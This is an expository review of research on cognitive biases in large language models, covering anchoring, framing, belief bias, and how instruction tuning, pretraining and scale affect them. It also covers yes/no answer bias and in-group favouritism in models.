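The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that some reported biases may not be errors. He counts a model's answer as biased only if the same answer would break a genuine norm of reasoning for a person, and he examines three alleged biases by this standard.

One concerns the effect of prior knowledge on conditional reasoning, as in the Wason task, where logic says to turn over the D and the 7 to check that every D has a 3 on its back. Thorstad follows the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who proposed in 1994 that people treat the rule as a hypothesis and choose the cards likely to tell them most about it. Suppose 10% of cards have a D and 20% have a 3, and it is equally likely at the outset that the rule holds or that letters and numbers are unrelated. The expected reduction in uncertainty from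 each card is:

| Card | Information (bits) |
|---|---|
| D | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.01 |

Most people choose the D and the 3, which are the two most informative cards. In an early version of Lampinen and colleagues' study, DeepMind's Chinchilla also tended to choose the equivalent of the 3. Five rounds of practice moved its answers towards the logical ones, and Thorstad takes this as a sign that the model could handle either interpretation.

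This defence works better for people than for models, because models chose cards like the F more often than people did in the later version of the study. The F is a poor choice on either interpretation, since it is logically irrelevant to the rule and is the least informative card in the table.

Thorstad is more convincing on availability bias, the tendency to judge things as common because examples come easily to mind. In 2023, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, one of which, "no interaction", made up 85.2% of the dataset. They then tested it on descriptions with the medical terms replaced by "N/A", expecting an unbiased model to choose each category 20% of the time. After training on all 25,296 examples, GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, which they scored as a bias of 52 points.

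Thorstad replies that, without other evidence, a reasonable judge relies on the base rate, so if anything GPT-3 relied on it too little. Tversky and Kahneman applied the same standard when they counted 0.5 as a mistaken answer after an uninformative sketch, whereas Lin and Ng's test would have counted the equivalent answer as unbiased. Lin and Ng's standard also depends on how researchers divide the categories. Merging the four kinds of interaction into one would raise the "unbiased" share for "no interaction" from 20% to 50%. Thorstad's defence does not cover every result, however, because after only 100 training examples GPT-3 chose "no interaction" 97.7% of the time, well above the base rate.

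The third case is anchoring in programming. In 2022, Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt gave two code-writing models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen, problems from a standard set of 164. Before each problem they placed a wrong solution with the right function name, up to eight lines of the correct answer, and then faulty lines, such as lines that printed a value instead of returning it. The models became less accurate and often copied the faulty lines. Thorstad objects that this code was relevant and partly correct, and that programmers rarely plant misleading code in their own files. Using the code was therefore reasonable unless the models gave it too much weight, which Jones and Steinhardt did not test.

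The same defence could cover the question about 87% in the budget item, but not a number that the prompt clearly describes as random.

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a summary of an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad accepted that at least one bias, the framing effect, is real and undesirable in models. His evidence came from *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (Talboy and Fuller, 2023), which tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard in two sessions six months apart. The classic framing problem describes two responses to a disease either by how many people they would save or by how many would die. The outcomes are the same under both descriptions, so a change of preference is hard to justify. In the later manuscript, Thorstad lists framing among several biases that still need assessment and does not concede any particular one.

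### Familiar puzzles, assigned roles and answer order

Many classic bias tests appear in textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the expected answer to a test without the habit of judgement the test is meant to measure. *Large language models and scientific discourse* (2026) examines this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door, which wins two times in three. When the researchers invented a new version of the problem, a group of models gave starkly different answers from a group of people. Models could also repeat a familiar answer after a small change to the problem had made that answer nonsensical.

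Contamination can distort a bias score in either direction. A model that has learned the textbook solution will look unbiased, whereas one that has learned how people typically respond will look biased. Writing new test items, as Lampinen and colleagues and Malberg and colleagues did, reduces the problem by preventing a model from relying on memorised wording, but the model could still recognise an anchoring test in a new setting.

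A prompt may also lead the model to imitate a person. Malberg and colleagues' items assign it a job, such as marketing manager, and it might answer as it predicts a manager would. This would produce human biases only if the model predicted that people would be biased. But Ku and colleagues report that models predicted people would choose between gambles much more rationally than they actually do. Predicting someone's choices is not the same as imitating that person, so the best check would be to run each item with and without the role.

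Models can also respond to the position of an answer: Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, note that changing the order of the options in multiple-choice questions affects performance. In a test with a single version of each question, a model that always chose the first option would look completely biased if the biased answer always came first. A paired test, which asks each question with and without the added element, is safer because a constant preference for one position affects both versions equally and cancels out. The preference doesn't cancel out if the added element makes the model rely more on position, for example by making the question more confusing.

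These problems cast doubt on many positive scores, but they do not explain why models often make mistakes that people don't. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, found that models' incorrect reasoning often differed from known human biases and that the same model could give very different answers to the same task. The reversed biases in models from 2025 and the unstable discounting curves of some models also count against the idea that models simply copy human biases.

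### A human bias that models may lack

If models absorbed all human biases, they should also show the less famous ones. In *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models*, Tanaka, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) looked for one of these, people's tendency to overlook cases in which a statement is true because there is nothing for it to describe. "Fewer than three of the circles are red" is true when no circle is red, but people often take it to mean that some are.

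Tanaka and colleagues adapted an experiment that others had run on people, replacing the pictures with written descriptions. In one condition, the first question in each pair used a sentence such as "At most two of the circles are blue", and half the time the only acceptable picture had no blue circles. The second question then asked whether "fewer than three" fitted a picture with none of the relevant colour. If accepting an empty case makes it easier to accept another, people who have just done so should say yes more often. The table shows how often each group accepted the empty case in the second question, both in this condition and after unrelated first questions:

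| | After unrelated questions | After "at most two" questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49.0% | 64.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.5% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 99.1% | 98.8% |

Within the "at most two" condition, Tanaka and colleagues compared answers given after an empty first picture with those given after a non-empty one. Accepting an empty case made Gemma and Llama less likely to accept another, but had no significant effect on GPT-5 nano. The researchers concluded that the neglect-zero effect may not occur in these models.

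The evidence is strongest for GPT-5 nano, which nearly always accepted the empty case. It is weaker for Gemma, because 192 of its 320 runs failed a basic accuracy check and Tanaka and colleagues considered their regression for this model inappropriate. Three smaller Gemma models failed the check in every run. Llama is the most doubtful case because, after unrelated questions, it rejected the empty case about as often as people did. Only its response to the earlier picture differed from theirs.

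The result for GPT-5 nano fits poorly with the text account. People usually write "fewer than three" when there is at least one, so a model that predicts text well should learn to expect at least one. But later training could have taught the model to read instructions literally, in which case it may have inherited the bias and then lost it.

### Telling convergence from copying

Thorstad also argues from the similarity between people and models. He reasons that different kinds of agent are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, so a response they share is probably rational. This argument works only if the agents are independent. Language models learned from human text, so they may have copied the mistakes they share with people.

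The most direct test, as for belief bias, is to change the human errors in the training text and keep everything else the same. If a new model trained on text without anchored estimates still showed anchoring, it could not have copied the bias from those estimates. Copying would be the better explanation if the bias faded. Wu and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test for order effects, because their networks favoured early positions without any human data. The test would be hard to run for anchoring in a large model, because researchers would have to find the anchored estimates in an enormous body of text.

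The details of an error provide evidence that is easier to collect. Two agents that develop the same shortcut independently should share the features that make it useful, but not its incidental details. For example, neither limited computation nor the order of a prompt obviously requires anchoring to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. A model that showed the same difference on new test items would probably have learned it from people.

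## At which training stage bias enters, and what scale does to it

Some developers release both a chatbot and the base model they trained it from, which lets researchers compare the two. Both have the same architecture and pretraining text, so if only the chatbot shows a bias, later training must have created the bias or brought it out.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, made this comparison for belief bias and two biases in choice, the certainty effect and the decoy effect. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome. People tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second pair only multiplies both chances by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility would choose the same prize both times. The decoy effect is the tendency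 to be drawn towards an option when a third option that is clearly worse than it is added.

The bias score here is the share of treatment prompts in which a model picks the option the bias favours, minus the same share for control prompts. For belief bias, the score is how much more accurate a model is when believability points to the right answer than when the argument uses made-up words.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
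|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned, with RLHF) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model on all three measures, although the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are cleaner because OpenAI did not publish everything that changed between its versions. The decoy effect was less consistent. Flan-T5 scored +0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product and −0.18 when it favoured the more expensive one. Flan-T5 already chose the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so its score could hardly rise.

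A base model can score near zero on a bias test and still be biased. If it does not process the prompt as a choice, its answers will not depend on the content of the question, so the treatment and control versions will give the same result. GPT-3 behaved like this in the decoy test, where it nearly always picked the last option. On syllogisms, accuracy and belief bias both rose from GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, which suggests that GPT-3 showed less bias because it was failing at the task.

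Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing the base models a few examples of the question format, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. Base Mistral's certainty effect then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about what the tuned version scored without examples. The examples revealed a bias that was present before instruction tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low.

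The researchers also tested the two groups of models differently, reading the tuned models' written answers but comparing the probabilities that the base models gave to a fixed list of answers. In a small check, the tuned models scored similarly with either method, so this difference probably explains little of the gap.

### Swapping the instruction data

If instruction tuning creates a bias, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If tuning only brings out biases from pretraining, the biases should depend on the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this by training each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both of the instruction datasets that the models' developers had used. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, and T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer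 format.

They repeated all four combinations with three random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new weights. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They then measured 32 biases: the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the certainty effect, and belief bias on valid arguments. Some of the scores, averaged over the three seeds, were:

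| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

For the first four biases, changing the base model made more difference than changing the instruction data. In-group bias and mental accounting (treating money differently depending on an arbitrary category) showed no such pattern.

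To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space and asked which way of grouping the points worked best. One measure of this is the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group and b is its average distance to those in the other group, its silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An average near 1 means tight, separate groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap.

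| Grouping | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |
| By instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| By pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 1.203 | 1.334 | 0.104 |

Grouping by pretrained model did as well on this measure as an algorithm that looked for groups in the scores. It also beat at least 95% of groupings with shuffled labels, but grouping by instruction data did not. When the researchers used separate scores for each of the benchmark's 200 scenarios, both groupings passed this test, with silhouettes of 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for instruction data. Instruction data therefore had a detectable effect, but a smaller one than the pretrained model had.

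Even under the better grouping, by base model, models with different base models were only 12% further apart than models with the same one, partly because the random seed had a large effect on some biases. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 had status-quo scores of −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 in its three runs, and T5 trained on Flan had in-group scores of −0.04, −0.08 and +0.67. A single training run can therefore give a misleading picture of a dataset's effect.

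The less resource-intensive training method may also have affected the results. Across all the biases, the average scores for OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan correlated with those of the developers' tuned models at 0.49 and 0.59, respectively. The framing effect differs most clearly between the base models in the table above, but its scores in the developers' versions are similar, at 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5. Belief bias still differs in those versions, at −0.32 for OLMo and 0.50 for T5.

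Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had trained without LoRA. Three were based on Meta's Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, and each was fine-tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by instruction data. This supports the main result, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the grouping by pretrained model would score highest by chance one time in ten.

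### What models with the same base share

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases in language models. Their experiment shows that the pretrained model matters, but not which part of pretraining is responsible. OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size, architecture, tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and objective. OLMo learned to predict the next token, while T5 learned to fill in missing passages. Any of these differences could make their biases differ, so the training text, the objective, or some causes that don't involve inheriting human biases could explain the result equally well.

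Comparing Llama 2 with Mistral makes architecture a less likely explanation, because the two models have similar designs. But their developers did not publish the pretraining text, so nobody can check whether differences in the text match the differences in bias. Each base model also comes from a single pretraining run. A second OLMo, pretrained on the same text from different starting weights, might have developed different biases.

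Clustering also measures only how models differ. If training on any large collection of human text produces about the same degree of anchoring, every model will have it, and anchoring will not help separate them into groups. Likewise, if the Tulu-2 and Flan instruction datasets both strengthen belief bias, comparing one with the other will not reveal it. The 2025 experiment therefore does not contradict the 2023 finding that tuned models are more biased than base models.

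OLMo's score for belief bias on valid arguments went from 0.04 before instruction tuning to −0.32 after its developers' tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. Tuning made the effect large in both models but in opposite directions, and these directions mostly stayed the same when the researchers swapped the tuning datasets. Itzhak and colleagues explain this with a "latent bias" that pretraining creates and tuning brings out, but they inferred it from the tuned models and did not measure it in the base models.

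Pretraining one model on different texts would be a more direct test of the text account, but Itzhak and colleagues judged it too expensive. Further training an existing model on selected text, such as partisan writing, costs less, but that model already has any biases from its original pretraining.

### Chat training and the preference for "no"

Some biases seem to arise after pretraining. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with language models on moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) responded to 13 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did,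 which is a preference for doing nothing even when acting would help more people.

The models also tended to answer "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain from acting, so their advice depended on how the question was worded. People did not show this tendency. Both biases appeared again with reworded dilemmas and with everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. Centaur's result suggests that the content of chat training caused the biases, rather than further training in itself. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to match what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. The abstract of *Large language models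 amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, another title for the same research, says only that the biases "likely arise" from this training.

The comparison covers one family of models and does not separate instruction tuning from preference training. As in the 2023 study, the base model may also have looked unbiased because it did not engage with the questions. If chat training is the cause, raters could have passed on the omission bias through their labels, since people have it too, and training could have amplified it. People do not share the preference for "no", so raters cannot have passed that on directly, but they may have rewarded caution, which the model then expressed by saying "no".

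A preference for "no" also appears outside moral questions. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks and found the opposite in models. In English, changing the answer options from neutral letters to "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This reversed bias is hard to explain as something models absorbed from people.

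The preference for "no" may have little to do with moral judgement. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that choosing "no" can reflect a preference for rejecting the proposal, for the word itself, or for its place in the list of options. Huang gave 20 dilemmas to ten recent models and measured how much their answers changed when a question asked whether they opposed an action instead of whether they approved of it. The score is

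b = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ is the probability of endorsing the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ is the probability when "no" endorses it. A model that always says "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so it scores −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 when the question listed "yes" first. Huang attributed −0.70 of this to a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for the last option. With "no" listed first, the preference for the last option favours "yes", so the score would be −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. When Huang replaced the words with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed no clear preference for approving or rejecting.

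GPT-5.6-Luna, with no reasoning, had the opposite problem. It scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.42, out of a maximum of 1. A test that only reverses the question would rank it among the least biased models.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text, which another model then classified. These decisions correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of the same actions (median 0.87). The models' judgments were thus fairly stable, but the yes-or-no format partly hid this. At least for the preference for "no", the base and chat versions of Llama that Cheung and colleagues tested may therefore differ in how they handle answer words rather than in how they judge a dilemma.

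### Larger and newer models

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that whether larger models reproduce human errors more faithfully depends on the kind of question. The text account might suggest that they do, since larger models predict text better. The study tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, with a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered each of 16 questions from classic psychology experiments 100 times.

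Six questions were about preferences. One of these has two versions. In the first, people receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. Most take the certain $500. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most gamble, although the final amounts are the same in both versions. The other ten questions were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability from a description and a base rate, and had correct answers.

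| Large recent model | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly correctly (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

As models became larger or newer, their answers to preference questions tended to become more human-like, while their answers to belief questions tended to become more correct. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. On belief questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly correct on two, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. In regressions across the four families, all of these trends were statistically significant except the rise in human-like preference answers with size. Larger models did, however, give significantly fewer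 rational answers to preference questions.

Bini and colleagues also used two newer tasks. In one, models saw a chart of a random series and forecast its next values. The series followed the rule

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

where ρ, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast is 10. People typically expect the series to stay closer to its current value, and a person who acted as if ρ were 0.5 would predict 25. The smaller models made this error, while the larger ones were close to the correct forecast. When forecasting five steps ahead, however, the larger models made it too. They also made it when the researchers told them the rule that generated the series, which does not affect people's forecasts.

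In the other task, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models' decisions depended more on how visually striking the past returns were, as people's decisions do. This matches the pattern for preference questions.

The effect of size is hard to isolate in these comparisons because newer models also had more training data, different architectures and different preference training. Even within a generation, the smaller version may have a different design. The study treats GPT-4o as a smaller GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either. Llama 3 8B and 70B give the clearest comparison of size because they have similar architectures and training data.

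Itzhak and colleagues' 2023 results only partly fit the pattern. GPT-4 had lower belief bias than text-davinci-003, as expected, and a stronger decoy effect when the decoy favoured the expensive product. But the certainty effect, also a preference bias, fell from 0.43 in text-davinci-003 to 0.20 in GPT-4. Within Flan-T5, the 11-billion-parameter version had higher bias scores than the 3-billion one on three of five measures. Its lower score for belief bias on invalid arguments was misleading, because the larger model made more mistakes on the neutral arguments used for comparison.

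### Why preferences and beliefs might diverge

Bini and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models' choices more human-like, because raters reward answers that match their own preferences, while more data and computing power help models answer belief questions correctly. This fits the label account, since a rater can recognise a wrong probability but has no correct answer to check a choice between gambles against. Bini and colleagues did not test this explanation, and all 12 models had gone through preference training, so the study cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of model size.

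The improvement on belief questions also fits the idea that some errors come from limited computation, but limited computation does not explain why preferences became more human-like. Training objectives explain little of either trend unless they changed between models.

The text account can explain both trends if models have learned from what people write about these experiments. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to a belief question, but for a preference question they usually report what most people chose. A larger model that has memorised more of this writing would be more accurate on beliefs and more human-like on preferences, without any change in how it makes judgements. Memorised textbooks cannot explain the results on new random series and share-price charts, though only six of the 12 models could read charts and do those tasks.

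The effects of different prompts are consistent with this explanation. When Bini and colleagues told the models to think of themselves as a rational investor who maximises expected utility, rational answers rose by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions, though the second increase was only marginally significant. Telling them to act as a real-world retail investor reduced rational answers to preference questions by 3.9%. The researchers then added more help to the first instruction on three questions about gambles. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce bias. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%.

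Bini and colleagues attribute the stronger bias to information overload. The summary may instead have made the prompt resemble writing about how people choose, so the models reproduced the choices described in such writing. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that describing a bias to a model can strengthen it.

Results from later models cast doubt on whether preferences keep becoming more human-like. Kraishan found that the framing effect, which Bini and colleagues' question about gains and losses also tests, was reversed in models from 2025 and later. In Huang's tests, neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how strongly the form of a question affected its answers. Claude Opus 5 was among the least affected models when it reasoned at its maximum setting, but with reasoning turned off, wording, the order of the options and the labels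 all influenced its answers.

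## In-group favouritism and zero-sum thinking in language models

The most direct tests of whether language models acquire a bias from text concern in-group favouritism. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) measured this bias in 77 language models and then trained some of them further on chosen text.

### How models complete "We are" and "They are"

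People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as when they are divided by which of two abstract painters they prefer. Hu and colleagues looked for a similarly general preference in language models by having them complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", which name no group. They collected at least 1,000 sentences of each kind from each model and used a separate program to classify every sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

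They then calculated two odds ratios, adjusted for sentence length and word variety. In-group solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for "They are". Out-group hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the same odds for "We are". A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, a solidarity ratio of 1.93 would mean that about 45% of the "We are" sentences were positive.

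Of the 56 models that could continue the two bare words, 52 showed in-group solidarity and 50 showed out-group hostility. Hu and colleagues made the same calculation for human sentences from four large collections of web text that developers use for pretraining, and for two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots:

| Who wrote the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
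|---|---|---|
| 56 models, given only the two words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| People, in web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models, in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

Under the text account, the models should match comparable human passages, here the sentences that begin with the same two words. Most models did, as 44 did not differ significantly from the human average on solidarity and 42 did not on hostility. The models' combined ratios are somewhat higher than the human ones, which could be a sign of amplification. A difference as small as that between 1.68 and 1.93 would be hard to detect in any single model with about 1,000 sentences of each kind.

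Across 13 model families, larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

### Changing the text

Hu and colleagues then took Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats and trained models from three families (GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) on one party's posts or the other's. This training used the ordinary next-token loss, without ratings or labels. Both biases grew, and hostility grew most:

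| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In-group solidarity | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| Out-group hostility | 1.83 | 6.50 |

One GPT-2 model trained on Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America", while one trained on Democratic posts completed it with "just as despicable as Trump supporters". Positive sentences became rarer after both "We are" and "They are", but the drop was smaller for "We are", so in-group solidarity rose.

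To find out which posts mattered, Hu and colleagues retrained the smallest GPT-2 on filtered versions of the data. They removed half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half reduced the biases only slightly. Removing all of one kind reduced them further, and removing all of both kinds brought them down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, with almost no in-group solidarity left.

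The architecture, objective and starting weights were the same each time, so the differences in the text must have caused the differences in bias. This is strong evidence that models pick up bias from text, comparable to the job-advice experiment in which Gaebler and colleagues flipped preference labels.

The models did not match their training text exactly, though. Removing half of the positive "we" sentences halves the odds that a "we" sentence is positive, so a perfect learner's solidarity ratio would also halve. GPT-2's fell only slightly. A perfect learner trained without any positive "we" sentences would almost never write a positive "We are" sentence, but GPT-2 still wrote them about as often as positive "They are" sentences. It presumably retained some patterns from pretraining. The filter also used a list of emotional words while the final measurement used a neural network, so the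 two would have classified some sentences differently.

These experiments show that text can create the bias. They don't show that pretraining text created the bias the models already had, although the close match between untuned models and web text makes that likely.

It is also debatable whether the gap is a cognitive bias, because the two kinds of sentence differ in more than group membership. On the web, "We are" often introduces an organisation promoting itself, while "they" can refer to burglars or a pair of shoes. A model can reproduce the difference by learning how people write about "us" and "them", without treating any group as its own. Malberg and colleagues came closer to measuring a biased decision when they had models choose who receives a reward. Hu and colleagues did not test whether partisan training affected such decisions.

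### Later training and other languages

Chatbots tend to give repetitive answers when asked to complete "We are", so Hu and colleagues first showed them a random sentence from the web. The chatbots' ratios were mostly below 2, and several showed no significant bias. Within model families, instruction tuning reduced hostility but not solidarity, and preference training reduced both.

The extra sentence in the prompt makes the result for preference training harder to interpret, because the base models' prompt contained only the two words. Changing the prompt alone affected the scores of the few models that could handle both versions, with both biases falling in one model and rising in another.

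Later training may reduce in-group favouritism, whereas Itzhak and colleagues found that the certainty effect and belief bias were stronger in tuned models. The reason may be that raters notice hostility more easily than a poor choice between gambles.

In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in Mandarin on ten Chinese models, which also treated "we" and "they" differently. In the paper's 2026 version, instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxic language was more persistent. Written Mandarin has a separate word for "they" for female groups, and several models produced more toxic sentences after this word than after the default one.

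### Models with an assigned identity

A chatbot has no obvious group of its own, so other researchers assign it one. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, told GPT-4o that it was a Republican or a Democrat and asked how far it agreed with six statements typical of each party. The scale ran from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), and they asked about each statement 100 times:

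| Assigned identity | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |

As a Republican, GPT-4o moved 2.43 points towards its own side's statements and 2.97 points away from the other side's. As a Democrat, it moved 0.41 points towards its own side's statements and about 1 point away from the other side's. Dong and colleagues concluded that bias against the out-group was at least as strong as bias in favour of the in-group.

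The limits of the scale could explain the difference. GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that its score could rise by only 0.57. The Republican identity moved the two scores by 54% and 55% of the possible distance, and the Democratic identity moved them by 72% and 69%. The two biases were therefore about equally strong on this measure.

An earlier experiment found a larger imbalance. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, gave ChatGPT an individualist identity in three Western languages and a collectivist one in three East Asian languages. On average, its answers moved three times as far away from the opposing values as they moved towards those of its assigned identity. The end of the scale may have limited some of these shifts too.

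GPT-4o may also have been playing its role accurately. Republicans and Democrats do disagree about policy, and the prompts described their views, for example by saying that a Republican believes the government should provide fewer services. When Dong and colleagues left out either the party's name or the description of its views, the shifts were much smaller. A person can also reject the other party's policies without treating its members unfairly.

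The standard is clearer in Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*. They assigned a model an identity based on race or ethnicity, nationality, or religion, and showed it one of 6,050 short accounts, such as one about a person who felt sad after a series of job rejections. The model rated how strongly that person felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. How sad someone felt does not depend on who reads about it, so changing the model's assigned identity should not change the rating.

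Hou and colleagues converted the average rating for each pair of identities into standard deviations and calculated

empathy gap = average for same-group pairs − average for different-group pairs

The gap averaged 2.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 for Qwen2 7B and 0.77 for Mistral 7B. For race and ethnicity, Llama 3.1 8B's gap with the simplest prompt was 1.73 standard deviations, or about 27 points on the 100-point scale. But the average gap was only 0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B, and for religion this larger model often rated members of its own group slightly lower.

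Some results suggest that the smaller Llama was predicting how a person with the assigned identity would react. Instructing it to stay strictly in role widened the nationality gap from 2.40 to as much as 3.78. Its lowest average rating came when a reader from Palestine judged a person from Israel, and its ratings were also low when a Ukrainian judged a Russian. A model could learn such patterns from text about these conflicts. Its answers would still be wrong, because Hou and colleagues asked about the writer's feelings, not the reader's sympathy. The larger Llama's smaller gap may mean that it followed the question more closely, but two sizes from one family are too few to show a trend.

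### Agents that trust similar agents

Assigned identities can also affect answers to factual questions. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, gave a model a one-sentence personal description and a multiple-choice question, along with the answers of two other agents. One agent's description resembled the model's own and the other's did not. In the main test both agents gave wrong answers, but different ones. Considering only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, Lei and colleagues calculated

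tribe coefficient = rate of adopting the similar agent's error − rate of adopting the dissimilar agent's error

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 4 to 21 percentage points as the contrast between the two agents increased. The coefficient rose from 1 to 20 points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 0 to 36 for Qwen3-8B, a small model. When Lei and colleagues hid the descriptions of the other agents, the preference mostly disappeared.

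They also tested what happened when one of the agents was right. With the greatest contrast between the agents, the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro was:

| Model | Both agents wrong | Only the dissimilar agent right | Only the similar agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 58% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 60% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28% | 50% | 86% |

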